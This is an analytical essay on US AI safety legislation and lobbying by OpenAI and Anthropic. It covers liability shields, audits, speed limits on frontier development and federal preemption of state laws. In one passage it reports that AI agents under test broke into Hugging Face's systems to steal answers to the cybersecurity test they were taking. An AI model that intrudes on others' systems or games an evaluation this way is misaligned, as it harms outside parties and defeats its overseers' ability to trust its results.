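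This explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. The bill required the protocol and the transparency report only of developers that wanted the liability shield. Without the shield, it would have done little except ban false statements in a certificate about federal testing. Transformer also quotes the sponsor calling the bill OpenAI's initiative. OpenAI may have cared more about harmonising the rules than about the shield, but it testified for a bill whose main legal effect was to limit liability. Since May, it has said it opposes that limit.

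Neither bill came to a vote in the Senate. SB 3444's deadline was extended three times before the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). SB 3261 had more visible support. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) lists seven co-sponsors by the end of February, including the Republican Sue Rezin. The bill was still waiting in the Senate on 15 May, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026).

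By then Edly-Allen had switched her support to SB 315, the audit bill that became law in July. She attributed the change to "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in negotiations (Moore, 2026, *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*). Both companies had hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, and both endorsed SB 315 before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The new law did not change victims' existing claims.

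There is too little evidence to credit Anthropic with stopping SB 3444's liability shield. Experts had told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass, and no public record shows why the subcommittee did not advance it.

### Does a conditional shield make developers safer?

A defender of SB 3444 could argue that clear duties, rather than uncertain lawsuits, improve developers' behaviour. If so, a state would lose little by giving up the lawsuits in exchange for sufficiently demanding duties.

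Clear duties probably help, because engineers can follow a written instruction to run a test more easily than an instruction to be reasonable. But a clear duty improves only the behaviour it describes. SB 3444 had clear terms on publishing documents but none on how safe a model had to be. A state can also impose clear duties without offering immunity, as California did when it required developers to publish their frameworks.

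The claim that lawsuits have no useful effect is more doubtful, because even an uncertain liability gives a company reason to take care. A company with a 10% chance of losing a $10 billion case faces an expected loss of $1 billion, and its insurers and investors have reason to ask how it plans to avoid that. A company that is unsure of the legal standard may also take extra care to avoid breaching it. These incentives are limited because catastrophes are rare, causation is hard to prove and victims may be unable to collect for much of the harm. Liability could also make developers too cautious. They receive only part of the benefit of a useful model, so the fear of paying for all its harms could make them hold back something that would have saved lives. This worry is weakest for the very largest harms, because the developer could not pay for all of them anyway.

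Nobody has measured how the prospect of a catastrophe lawsuit affects AI developers. Developers do face smaller lawsuits. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Cutinello's hearing that at least seven families had sued AI companies after children's suicides. SB 3444 would not have affected individual cases like these, so it would have done little for a company worried about the lawsuits it was already facing.

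The best feature of the conditions was that a developer would have lost its immunity if it broke its own protocol before release. For a large company, losing immunity could matter far more than SB 53's $1 million fine. But this would also have encouraged companies to promise less, because each test a developer committed to, especially a difficult one, would have given it another way to lose its protection. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that the requirement was very weak and the protection nearly total.

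Stricter conditions could fix some of this. In the earlier example, a legislature could make the $100 million safeguard a condition of protection, and the developer might then buy it. But the legislature would have to know that the safeguard existed and was worth the money. If a better one appeared the next year, a protected developer would have little financial reason to adopt it until the law changed. Liability is most useful where legislators know least, so giving it up in a trade is a bad idea while the science of testing is still new.

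### A shield and a presumption

Niedermeyer called SB 3444's protection a "safe harbor", a term people also use for a much milder rule. Under that rule, if a developer met certain conditions, a court presumes that it took reasonable care, but victims can still present evidence that it did not.

Suppose a developer publishes a good protocol, follows it and releases a model. The developer never checks whether the model's safeguards work in less common languages, although all its main rivals do. Someone uses this gap to get help with a biological weapon, and 300 people die. The developer was arguably careless, but it was not reckless, because the danger had not occurred to anyone there.

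| Rule | What the victims must prove, besides the model's role | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing about the developer's care | The developer pays |
| Ordinary negligence | The developer did not take reasonable care | It pays if the court finds the missing test careless |
| Presumption of reasonable care | Enough to overcome the presumption | It may pay, since its rivals ran the test |
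| SB 3444 | Recklessness, intent or a failure to meet the conditions | It pays nothing |

A presumption leaves developers some incentive to look for dangers that the protocol missed. Its effect depends on the wording. Victims in a negligence case normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so a weak presumption would change little, but one that required unusually strong evidence to overcome it could work almost like a liability shield. SB 1047 was milder still, because it directed courts to consider the quality of a developer's protocol without presuming anything from it.

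A presumption does not guarantee a developer an early end to a lawsuit. The company may still have to hand over internal documents and defend its decisions at trial, which is expensive even for a careful company. But this process is also how a court would discover that the company had not run a test that its rivals had.

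## Requests for mandatory audits and limits on release

A licensing agency can refuse a developer permission in advance, unlike a court, which can judge the developer's care only after something has gone wrong. On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence of any company that broke the agency's safety standards. He also wanted tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself, and audits by independent experts, but he offered no bill text for any of these proposals.

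Two years later OpenAI was asking for much less. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, with relief from state laws for developers that joined. That May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

By June 2026 OpenAI wanted binding rules again, though not licences. Its policy agenda of 3 June argued that a federal law should require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models, build up a pool of independent assessors and track progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI with little human help (OpenAI, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology points out that under OpenAI's blueprint for that law, the evaluator cannot block a release, even if the model does badly. The institute adds that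 most of what the system needs does not exist yet, and that policymakers, not OpenAI, would have to do much of the work of creating it.

### Audits in Illinois, auditors in California

SB 315 in Illinois is the clearest case of OpenAI and Anthropic backing a binding audit. Both companies endorsed the bill before it passed, although legislators in California and New York had cut the same requirement from their own bills a year earlier. But the yearly audit checks only whether a developer follows its own safety framework.

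A Massachusetts Senate proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models' catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute over the proposal between Anthropic and the two other companies, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI says it supports independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation but would prefer technical assessments to be required at the federal level. OpenAI may therefore object to the four-monthly evaluations rather than to outside checking in general.

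On 9 September OpenAI endorsed two California bills on AI auditing. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, described SB 813 as a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would set rules on AI auditors' registration, independence and accountability. Neither description includes a requirement that developers hire an auditor, so California could end up with accredited auditors but no state law requiring frontier developers to use them.

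Lehane endorsed four bills that day. He wrote that OpenAI had declined to endorse "some of these" in the past but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He did not say which ones, so it is unclear whether SB 813 and AB 1405 were among them.

It is also uncertain whether SB 813 and AB 1405 became law. Lehane wrote on Wednesday 9 September that all four bills were on their way to Governor Newsom. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported that Newsom had signed two of them the day before, but did not say which. Lehane may have finished his text before the signing, or the outlet may be wrong.

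### OpenAI's call for federal rules

Lehane mainly asked for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation, which he wanted Congress to pass before adjourning. The law would cover a handful of well-resourced laboratories but not start-ups. It would require common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards worked and monitor their models for misalignment, which he defined as a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries.

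One unusually concrete request would require a developer to notify another organisation promptly in writing if the developer's model, while under development or evaluation, bypassed that organisation's security without permission and reached its protected systems or confidential data.

Lehane did not specify a capability threshold, a deadline for incident reports, a penalty, or who could stop a release. The Next Web lists mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment among the rules OpenAI wanted, but Lehane mentioned such a gate as a step OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model, not as something Congress should require. He wrote that governments should set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop, but he left defining them for later.

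### Anthropic's three versions

Anthropic published its plan in June, days after OpenAI's. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wanted mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. According to The Decoder, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect. Quartz (2026) reports that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The government could also block a model, which OpenAI's plan did not allow.

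In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) summarises Politico's report. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own, and a spokesperson called its contents sensible policies that Congress should act on.

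The word "imminent" could allow a dangerous model to be released. Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The danger is severe and foreseeable, but nobody has tried to use the model this way, and perhaps nobody will for a year. A court could well decide that the risk is not imminent, and the release would go ahead. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had asked for a power to block or deter models that pose a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm, which would probably cover this case.

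Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thought the draft arguably made a dangerous release harder to stop than under current law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. He described the text as a translation of the June framework into legislative language, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. That does not explain why the draft's test for blocking a model is stricter than the framework's. Within days the company promised a revision, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

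Amodei set out a third version on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called it an "early outline" of legislation with five elements. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, describes them:

- a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and not just at release;
- testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block both releases and internal training;
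- evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervisors;
- a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help to improve the next one;
- thresholds of capability that a developer may not cross without matching gains in safety and security.

The table compares the three versions.

| | June framework | October draft bill | November outline |
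|---|---|---|---|
| When the government may block a model | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Foreseeable, imminent risk above a fixed size | After testing, or if safety lags behind capability |
| Can it block training? | The stated power concerns deployment | The stated power concerns release or use | Yes |
| Who tests | Independent evaluators, with a system for assigning them | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay if the fee does not depend on the result | Government or licensed outsiders, plus evaluators inside the company |
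| State laws | Stay unless federal law is at least as strict | Some fall | States may go further in most areas |

The November outline is the strictest of the three, but only the October version exists as a bill. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei conceded in a post on 7 December that Anthropic should not have presented the draft as a complete bill, and that its override of state laws was too broad. He promised that Anthropic would support the five elements in state and federal bills, or seek amendments to align existing bills with them.

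### Two kinds of speed limit

Amodei's waiting period is meant to stop a loop in which each model quickly builds a better one, leaving people no time to examine any of them. He proposed that the law set it at 60 to 90 days. Legislators would have to define "significantly more capable", since a developer could otherwise release many small improvements and never wait. They would also have to decide what counts as helping to build the next model. Writing code for its training run clearly counts, but summarising research papers for the engineers is a harder case.

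Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, though its safety and security teams may use it. The wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

Häggström (2026), a critic who wants AI development to stop altogether, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of the loop from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while the proposed legal minimum would give between 360 and 540 days. These figures are upper limits on the time gained, because researchers could keep using the previous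 model while they waited.

OpenAI's speed limits restrict how capable a model may become before safety catches up, rather than how soon a developer may use it. On 1 November, Lehane told *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) that OpenAI would talk "more and more about the concept of speed limits" after the midterm elections, and the article described plans for mandatory safeguards. Three weeks later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He described these as an industry standard, so they would be voluntary unless a government enforced them.

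Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He argued that a lower score means greater general ability. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that scores are hard to compare between companies, because developers usually calculate perplexity per token and Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do.

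The logarithm of perplexity is a model's total prediction error on a text divided by the number of tokens, so it depends on how the model splits the text. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total error of 600, but one splits the page into 800 tokens and the other into 1,000. The first scores 0.75 and the second 0.60, so a rule blocking models that score below 0.70 would allow the first and stop the second. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but the companies would need to agree on that method and on the text.

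A company post of 30 November, which Altman co-signed, still left out the main details. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but that OpenAI specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence a developer would need to pass it. Without a threshold, nobody can tell which developers the limit would stop. A threshold just beyond OpenAI's best model would bind OpenAI first, while a higher one might bind nobody for a year.

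### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Elon Musk of xAI and Altman all agreed within hours, according to Parekh, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. But agreeing that AI should advance more slowly doesn't commit anyone to a particular law. Hassabis, Nadella and Musk could still oppose giving the government power to block training.

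Google differed with Anthropic over mandatory evaluations in its stance on the Massachusetts bill, which suggests that this gap is real. Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House Accord, but neither that voluntary pact nor the September statements amount to a position on Amodei's five elements. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

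### Why the requests grew stricter

Both companies give new capabilities as their reason. Lehane cited Astra and early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated the acceleration that alarmed him to roughly the summer of 2026. The explanation is plausible, because models that find thousands of software vulnerabilities or do several days of a researcher's work pose dangers that earlier ones did not. But it fits OpenAI's longer record less well, because the company went from asking for licences in 2023 to asking for a voluntary partnership in 2025, even as models improved enormously.

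In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realized its own tests had caused it, and had already told law enforcement by then. The break-in seems to have alarmed many people inside and outside the companies.

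The Hugging Face breach in July cannot explain why OpenAI and Anthropic asked for binding rules in June, or why they endorsed SB 315, but it probably explains some of what OpenAI added in September. The duty to notify an organisation whose security a model has breached fits that case almost exactly. In July, though, OpenAI did not know in time that there was anything to report, so that duty would have achieved little by itself, and the monitoring requirement would have mattered more.

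Politics could also explain the timing. OpenAI asked for licences under a Democratic president, for a voluntary partnership soon after Donald Trump returned to office, and for mandatory rules in the year voters were about to elect a less friendly Congress. VandeHei and Allen report that Lehane's team had been stockpiling proposals since August, in part to suit the new political situation in Washington. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. A company that expects strict legislation has good reason to help write a milder version first, and Lehane did urge Congress to act before it adjourned. But politics does not explain everything either, since OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, when a Democrat was still president.

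Public opinion is hard to separate from the election, because voters' worries could influence a company directly, through its customers and staff, or through the politicians they elect. VandeHei and Allen describe a backlash against data centres in both parties, and Lehane told them of the public's "incredible anxiety".

The Next Web offers a commercial explanation, arguing that a rich laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's September list, so the law would cost OpenAI little and a smaller rival a great deal. David Sacks has similarly called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. The cost argument is weaker for the smallest companies, which Lehane wanted to exempt, than for a company that is about to reach the frontier and has not yet built a large safety department.

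The other version is more favourable to the companies. A developer that slows down alone falls behind the rest. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by defecting although all would be better off if they cooperated. A law that slows every developer removes that disadvantage. Self-interest and concern about catastrophe therefore lead to the same request, so the request alone is not enough to tell which one motivates a company. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the two can stay aligned, and observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering.

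Better evidence of the companies' motives may arrive in January. If the new Congress takes up a bill stricter than either company has proposed, a developer that changed its position because of the danger should be willing to accept it, while one that wanted to forestall a harsher law should defend the milder text. Dated lobbying drafts could also show whether OpenAI was privately asking for mandatory assessment before Democrats looked likely to win, which would make the election a less convincing explanation for its change. A test for commercial motives is whether a developer supports a limit that would hold back its own next model but not its rivals' models.

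### What the requests would cost the companies

By this standard, SB 315 counts most, because it has been enacted and its audit requirement will apply to both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's other endorsements count for less. Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, but in August 2025 he had asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's rules by other means. Of the four bills he endorsed in September, AB 1864 deals most directly with catastrophe, but it would require companies that make synthetic DNA, not OpenAI, to screen their orders.

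On federal law, Lehane wrote that several serious proposals were taking shape and that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". He didn't name any of the proposals, which leaves the company free to support whichever bill burdens it least. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally funds a super PAC that campaigns against state AI rules.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic backed a stricter bill, Illinois SB 3261, which would have forbidden it to release a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. But the October draft, the only federal bill Anthropic is known to have written, would have narrowed the government's power to stop its models. The company's public proposals in June and November were both stricter than the text it was circulating in private. Cimino attributes part of the gap to Anthropic still working out whether the newest ideas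 could become legislative language. That explanation is reasonable for the speed limit, which Amodei had hardly begun to describe, but not for the power to block a release, which was already in the June plan.

Both companies have also made sacrifices that no law required. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, moved more than a hundred technical staff to safety and security work, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei considers six weeks a long delay because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. These sacrifices make it harder to dismiss the companies' requests as mere publicity.

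But a company can reverse a pause as easily as it began one, and Anthropic calls its measures experiments. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced them, so investors did not seem to expect much harm from them. By contrast, a company could not drop a statutory wait of 60 to 90 days when a rival caught up. Such a wait would most hurt the developer whose own models speed up its research the most.

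## Federal preemption of state AI laws

Any federal law of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic now want has to settle what happens to existing state laws. Since early 2025, several of the largest companies have asked the federal government to override those laws, but they have differed considerably on what should replace them.

### A minimum, a replacement or a ban

A federal minimum sets requirements for the whole country and lets states add to them. California's SB 53 would stay in force under such a law, and the state could still restore the audit requirement its legislators cut in 2025. A developer would have to comply with both laws, but one document could often satisfy both.

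A federal standard that replaces state law would stop California from enforcing SB 53 wherever the two overlapped. The standard might protect Californians more or less than SB 53 does, but California's legislators could not add anything that Congress had left out.

A ban on state AI laws with no federal standard to replace them would also stop California from enforcing SB 53, so safety frameworks would become voluntary again.

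Replacing state laws with a federal standard can have the same effect as banning them. If Congress overrides state laws immediately but gives companies a year to meet the new federal duties, companies have no binding duties during that year. If the federal standard is voluntary, they have no binding duties even after that.

### The 2025 consultation

When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all asked it to override state AI laws, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The table shows the main companies' comments alongside their positions on the moratorium Congress considered a few months later.

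| Company | Comments on the Action Plan | Ten-year moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Override state laws, with a "purely voluntary" national framework | Its chief lobbyist backed preemption |
| Google | Override state laws, with a unified national framework for frontier models | A lobbyist reportedly pushed for it |
| Meta | Override state laws that conflict with the administration's agenda | A lobbyist reportedly pushed for it |
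| Amazon | Complained of a patchwork but did not explicitly ask for preemption | A lobbyist reportedly pushed for it |
| Microsoft | Did not mention preemption | A lobbyist reportedly pushed for it |
| Anthropic | Did not mention preemption | Its chief executive opposed it |

OpenAI's request is hard to distinguish from a ban on state AI laws, since a voluntary framework would have bound nobody. TechNet wanted a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted", which could have lasted indefinitely if Congress never adopted any. Anthropic, a TechNet member at the time, soon publicly opposed such a moratorium.

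### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* describes a clause in the bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems, with an exemption for laws that impose criminal penalties. The clause included no federal standard. California's SB 53 was still a bill, and under the clause the state could have passed it but not enforced it.

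Senator Cruz softened the clause to fit the Senate's budget rules. In the revised version, a state that took money from a new $500 million broadband fund and kept regulating AI risked losing its share of a $42.5 billion programme. California could have kept its AI laws by refusing the new money. Obsolete points out that the larger programme was worth 22% of Montana's state budget but only 0.3% of New York's. The threat was therefore weaker for New York, whose legislature had just passed the RAISE Act.

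Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in a *New York Times* article, and warned that it would stop states from acting while there was no national policy. Lehane posted in support of preemption, and Altman said that a patchwork of state rules would probably be "a real mess". The *Financial Times* reported that a lobbyist for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was pushing for the moratorium. If that report is correct, Microsoft's silence in the consultation did not mean that it objected.

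An unnamed lobbyist told Obsolete that the proposal had come from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the big technology companies "all wanted it" but had avoided asking for anything so sweeping. This is one person's account, and Anthropic's public opposition contradicts the claim that all the companies wanted it.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. The vote is weak evidence of senators' views on catastrophe provisions, because they had good reason to protect other state AI laws whatever they thought of frontier models. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general had warned that the moratorium would wipe out laws against AI-generated explicit material, deceptive deepfakes and phone scams.

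### The defence bill and the executive order

By November 2025, Republicans were looking for another way to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but the final text did not include it. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states.

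An executive order cannot repeal a state law. EPIC, a privacy group that has contested every federal attempt at preemption since that December, maintains that neither a president nor an agency can override one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An agency could, however, if Congress gave it the power to override state AI laws. SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after the order.

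Individual companies' positions on these two attempts are less clear than their positions on the moratorium. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes nearly a year of pressure on Congress from "the tech lobby" to block state laws, but that phrase could include both companies that wanted a strong federal law and companies that wanted none.

### The Great American AI Act

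On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that contained a federal standard. Obernolte had told a conference in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing", but he then backed the moratorium, which set no federal standard to replace the state laws. The draft would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws about how people use or sell AI systems.

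Trahan's office published a Q&A saying that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft itself doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The table compares the draft with SB 53, based mostly on the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis.

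| | SB 53 | June 2026 draft | Effect for California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | All frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Only those above $50 million, with heavier duties above $500 million | Slightly weaker |
| Theft of model weights | Report if death or injury results | Report even if nobody is hurt | Stronger |
| Model deceives its developer | Report if it materially raises catastrophic risk | Not in the definition of an incident | Weaker |
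| Outside checking | None | Licensed auditor within a year, then every six months | Much stronger |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 15 days | None |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation | Depends on the case |

The auditor would have judged whether a developer's precautions were adequate, as well as whether the developer followed its own framework. This goes well beyond Illinois's yearly audit. But New York and Illinois would have lost their 72-hour reporting deadline and their fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

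*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) makes the strongest case for federal involvement. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft federal framework the best anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. Under SB 53, a company can meet every requirement with a document that has almost no substance, and he gives xAI's short and general framework as an example. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for such documents. It would also have let CAISI license auditors and withdraw their licences. Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write rules for its audits, so auditors there may compete to be the least demanding.

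He also noted that the draft left unclear what would happen to a developer whose auditor found its precautions inadequate, and that it protected whistleblowers only if they reported a breach of federal law, although a dangerous project can be legal.

Preemption was his main objection. He would have accepted a "one-to-one" trade, in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents displaced only state rules on those subjects. But no earlier federal law had used the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure which other state laws a court would strike down. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected to any override of state laws, saying it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

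The draft's own transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast. California could then presumably have enforced SB 53 again, unless it had repealed the law.

OpenAI was fairly warm about the draft but stopped short of endorsing it. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called it "a productive step forward" and many of its provisions "worthy of support". TechNet hoped the draft would advance discussion of national rules that avoid conflicting state regulation. Anthropic's proposals in 2026 ranged from overriding some state laws to letting states go further in most areas.

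### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors introduced a revised bill on 23 July, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The new bill narrowed the preemption and dropped most of the material unrelated to frontier safety. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed it, and Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Both statements serve the sponsors' interests. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *What They're Saying* lists no AI developer among the supporters, although companies may have commented elsewhere.

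The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two tiers of developer, based on revenue and AI development spending over three years. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion. It would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor each year to check that it complies. A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, and a licensed organisation would also assess whether its precautions are good enough. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending would have to publish a framework, which SB 53 does not require of it. A company that earned $600 million last year but spent only $900 million on AI over three years would be exempt from the federal requirements, though SB 53 covers it.

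The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If a company trained a dangerous model for $200 million in 2029, the department could not extend the framework duty to that company. California could not either, if the preemption clause covered the company.

The bill's timing is another weakness. Preemption would begin immediately, before the audit system existed, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, so a developer might have no enforceable duty to publish or follow one for up to a year. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill but asked Congress to leave state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready. That change would add little burden for companies, since they already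 have to comply with SB 53.

Accounts also differ on whether the preemption ends. Americans for Responsible Innovation found no expiry date, while Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that it would last three years, the term in the June draft.

### The Senate talks of September 2026

Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating a stricter proposal. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that developers would have to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks, and that the government could block unsafe models, though companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The proposal might also let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants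 to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

States would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as someone using AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon, which SB 53 covers. California would have given up some disclosure rules in exchange for a federal duty of care and a power to stop a release, neither of which it has. This would probably have been a good trade in principle, but the negotiators never published a text.

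By late September the talks had stalled, and several obstacles had become visible:

- The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, Stan reported. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.
- Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted testing at the national laboratories and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.
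- President Trump called the danger a "hoax", and Speaker Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves.
- The House was due to sit for only one week before the election, and the Senate for three.

Cruz had also cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. He told Everett and Gold that there was still no bipartisan agreement on the bill. The short calendar explains why the bill did not pass in September, but the dispute over testing better explains why the senators had failed to agree on a text. The president's hostility also gave Republicans little reason to hurry.

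None of these accounts attributes the breakdown to a company. OpenAI had supported the talks, although two years earlier it had opposed a duty of care in SB 1047. Its main objection then was that states should not write such rules, so supporting a federal version is at least consistent with that position.

By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the House bill as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the next Congress to want heavier regulation but notes that a bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Democrats will control both houses, but overriding a veto takes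 a two-thirds vote in each.

### The argument from differing state laws

Almost every company that asks for preemption complains of a "patchwork" of state laws. The full argument is that these laws conflict, that complying with all of them is costly, that compliance takes money and effort away from safety work or innovation, and that only a federal law can solve the problem.

Two state laws conflict in the strict sense if obeying one means breaking the other. A journalist at Obsolete publicly asked supporters of the moratorium for an example. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that supported it, replied that state bills used 57 different definitions of AI, but he did not name two laws that a company could not obey together. California's law gives people the right to have their data deleted but makes an exception for data that another law requires a company to keep, which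 resolves an apparent conflict with Colorado's rule that employers keep hiring data.

The three frontier laws are similar enough that a developer can comply with all of them by following the strictest rule on each subject.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | How to satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes | Publish one detailed framework |
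| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | Hire one auditor a year |
| Filing on ownership | No | Yes | Yes | File in two states |

The companies' argument is stronger for future laws than for current ones. New York's new office can write its own rules, and Massachusetts is considering requiring evaluations every four months. If ten more states each required a different test by a different auditor, the laws might not conflict, but complying with all of them would be a serious burden.

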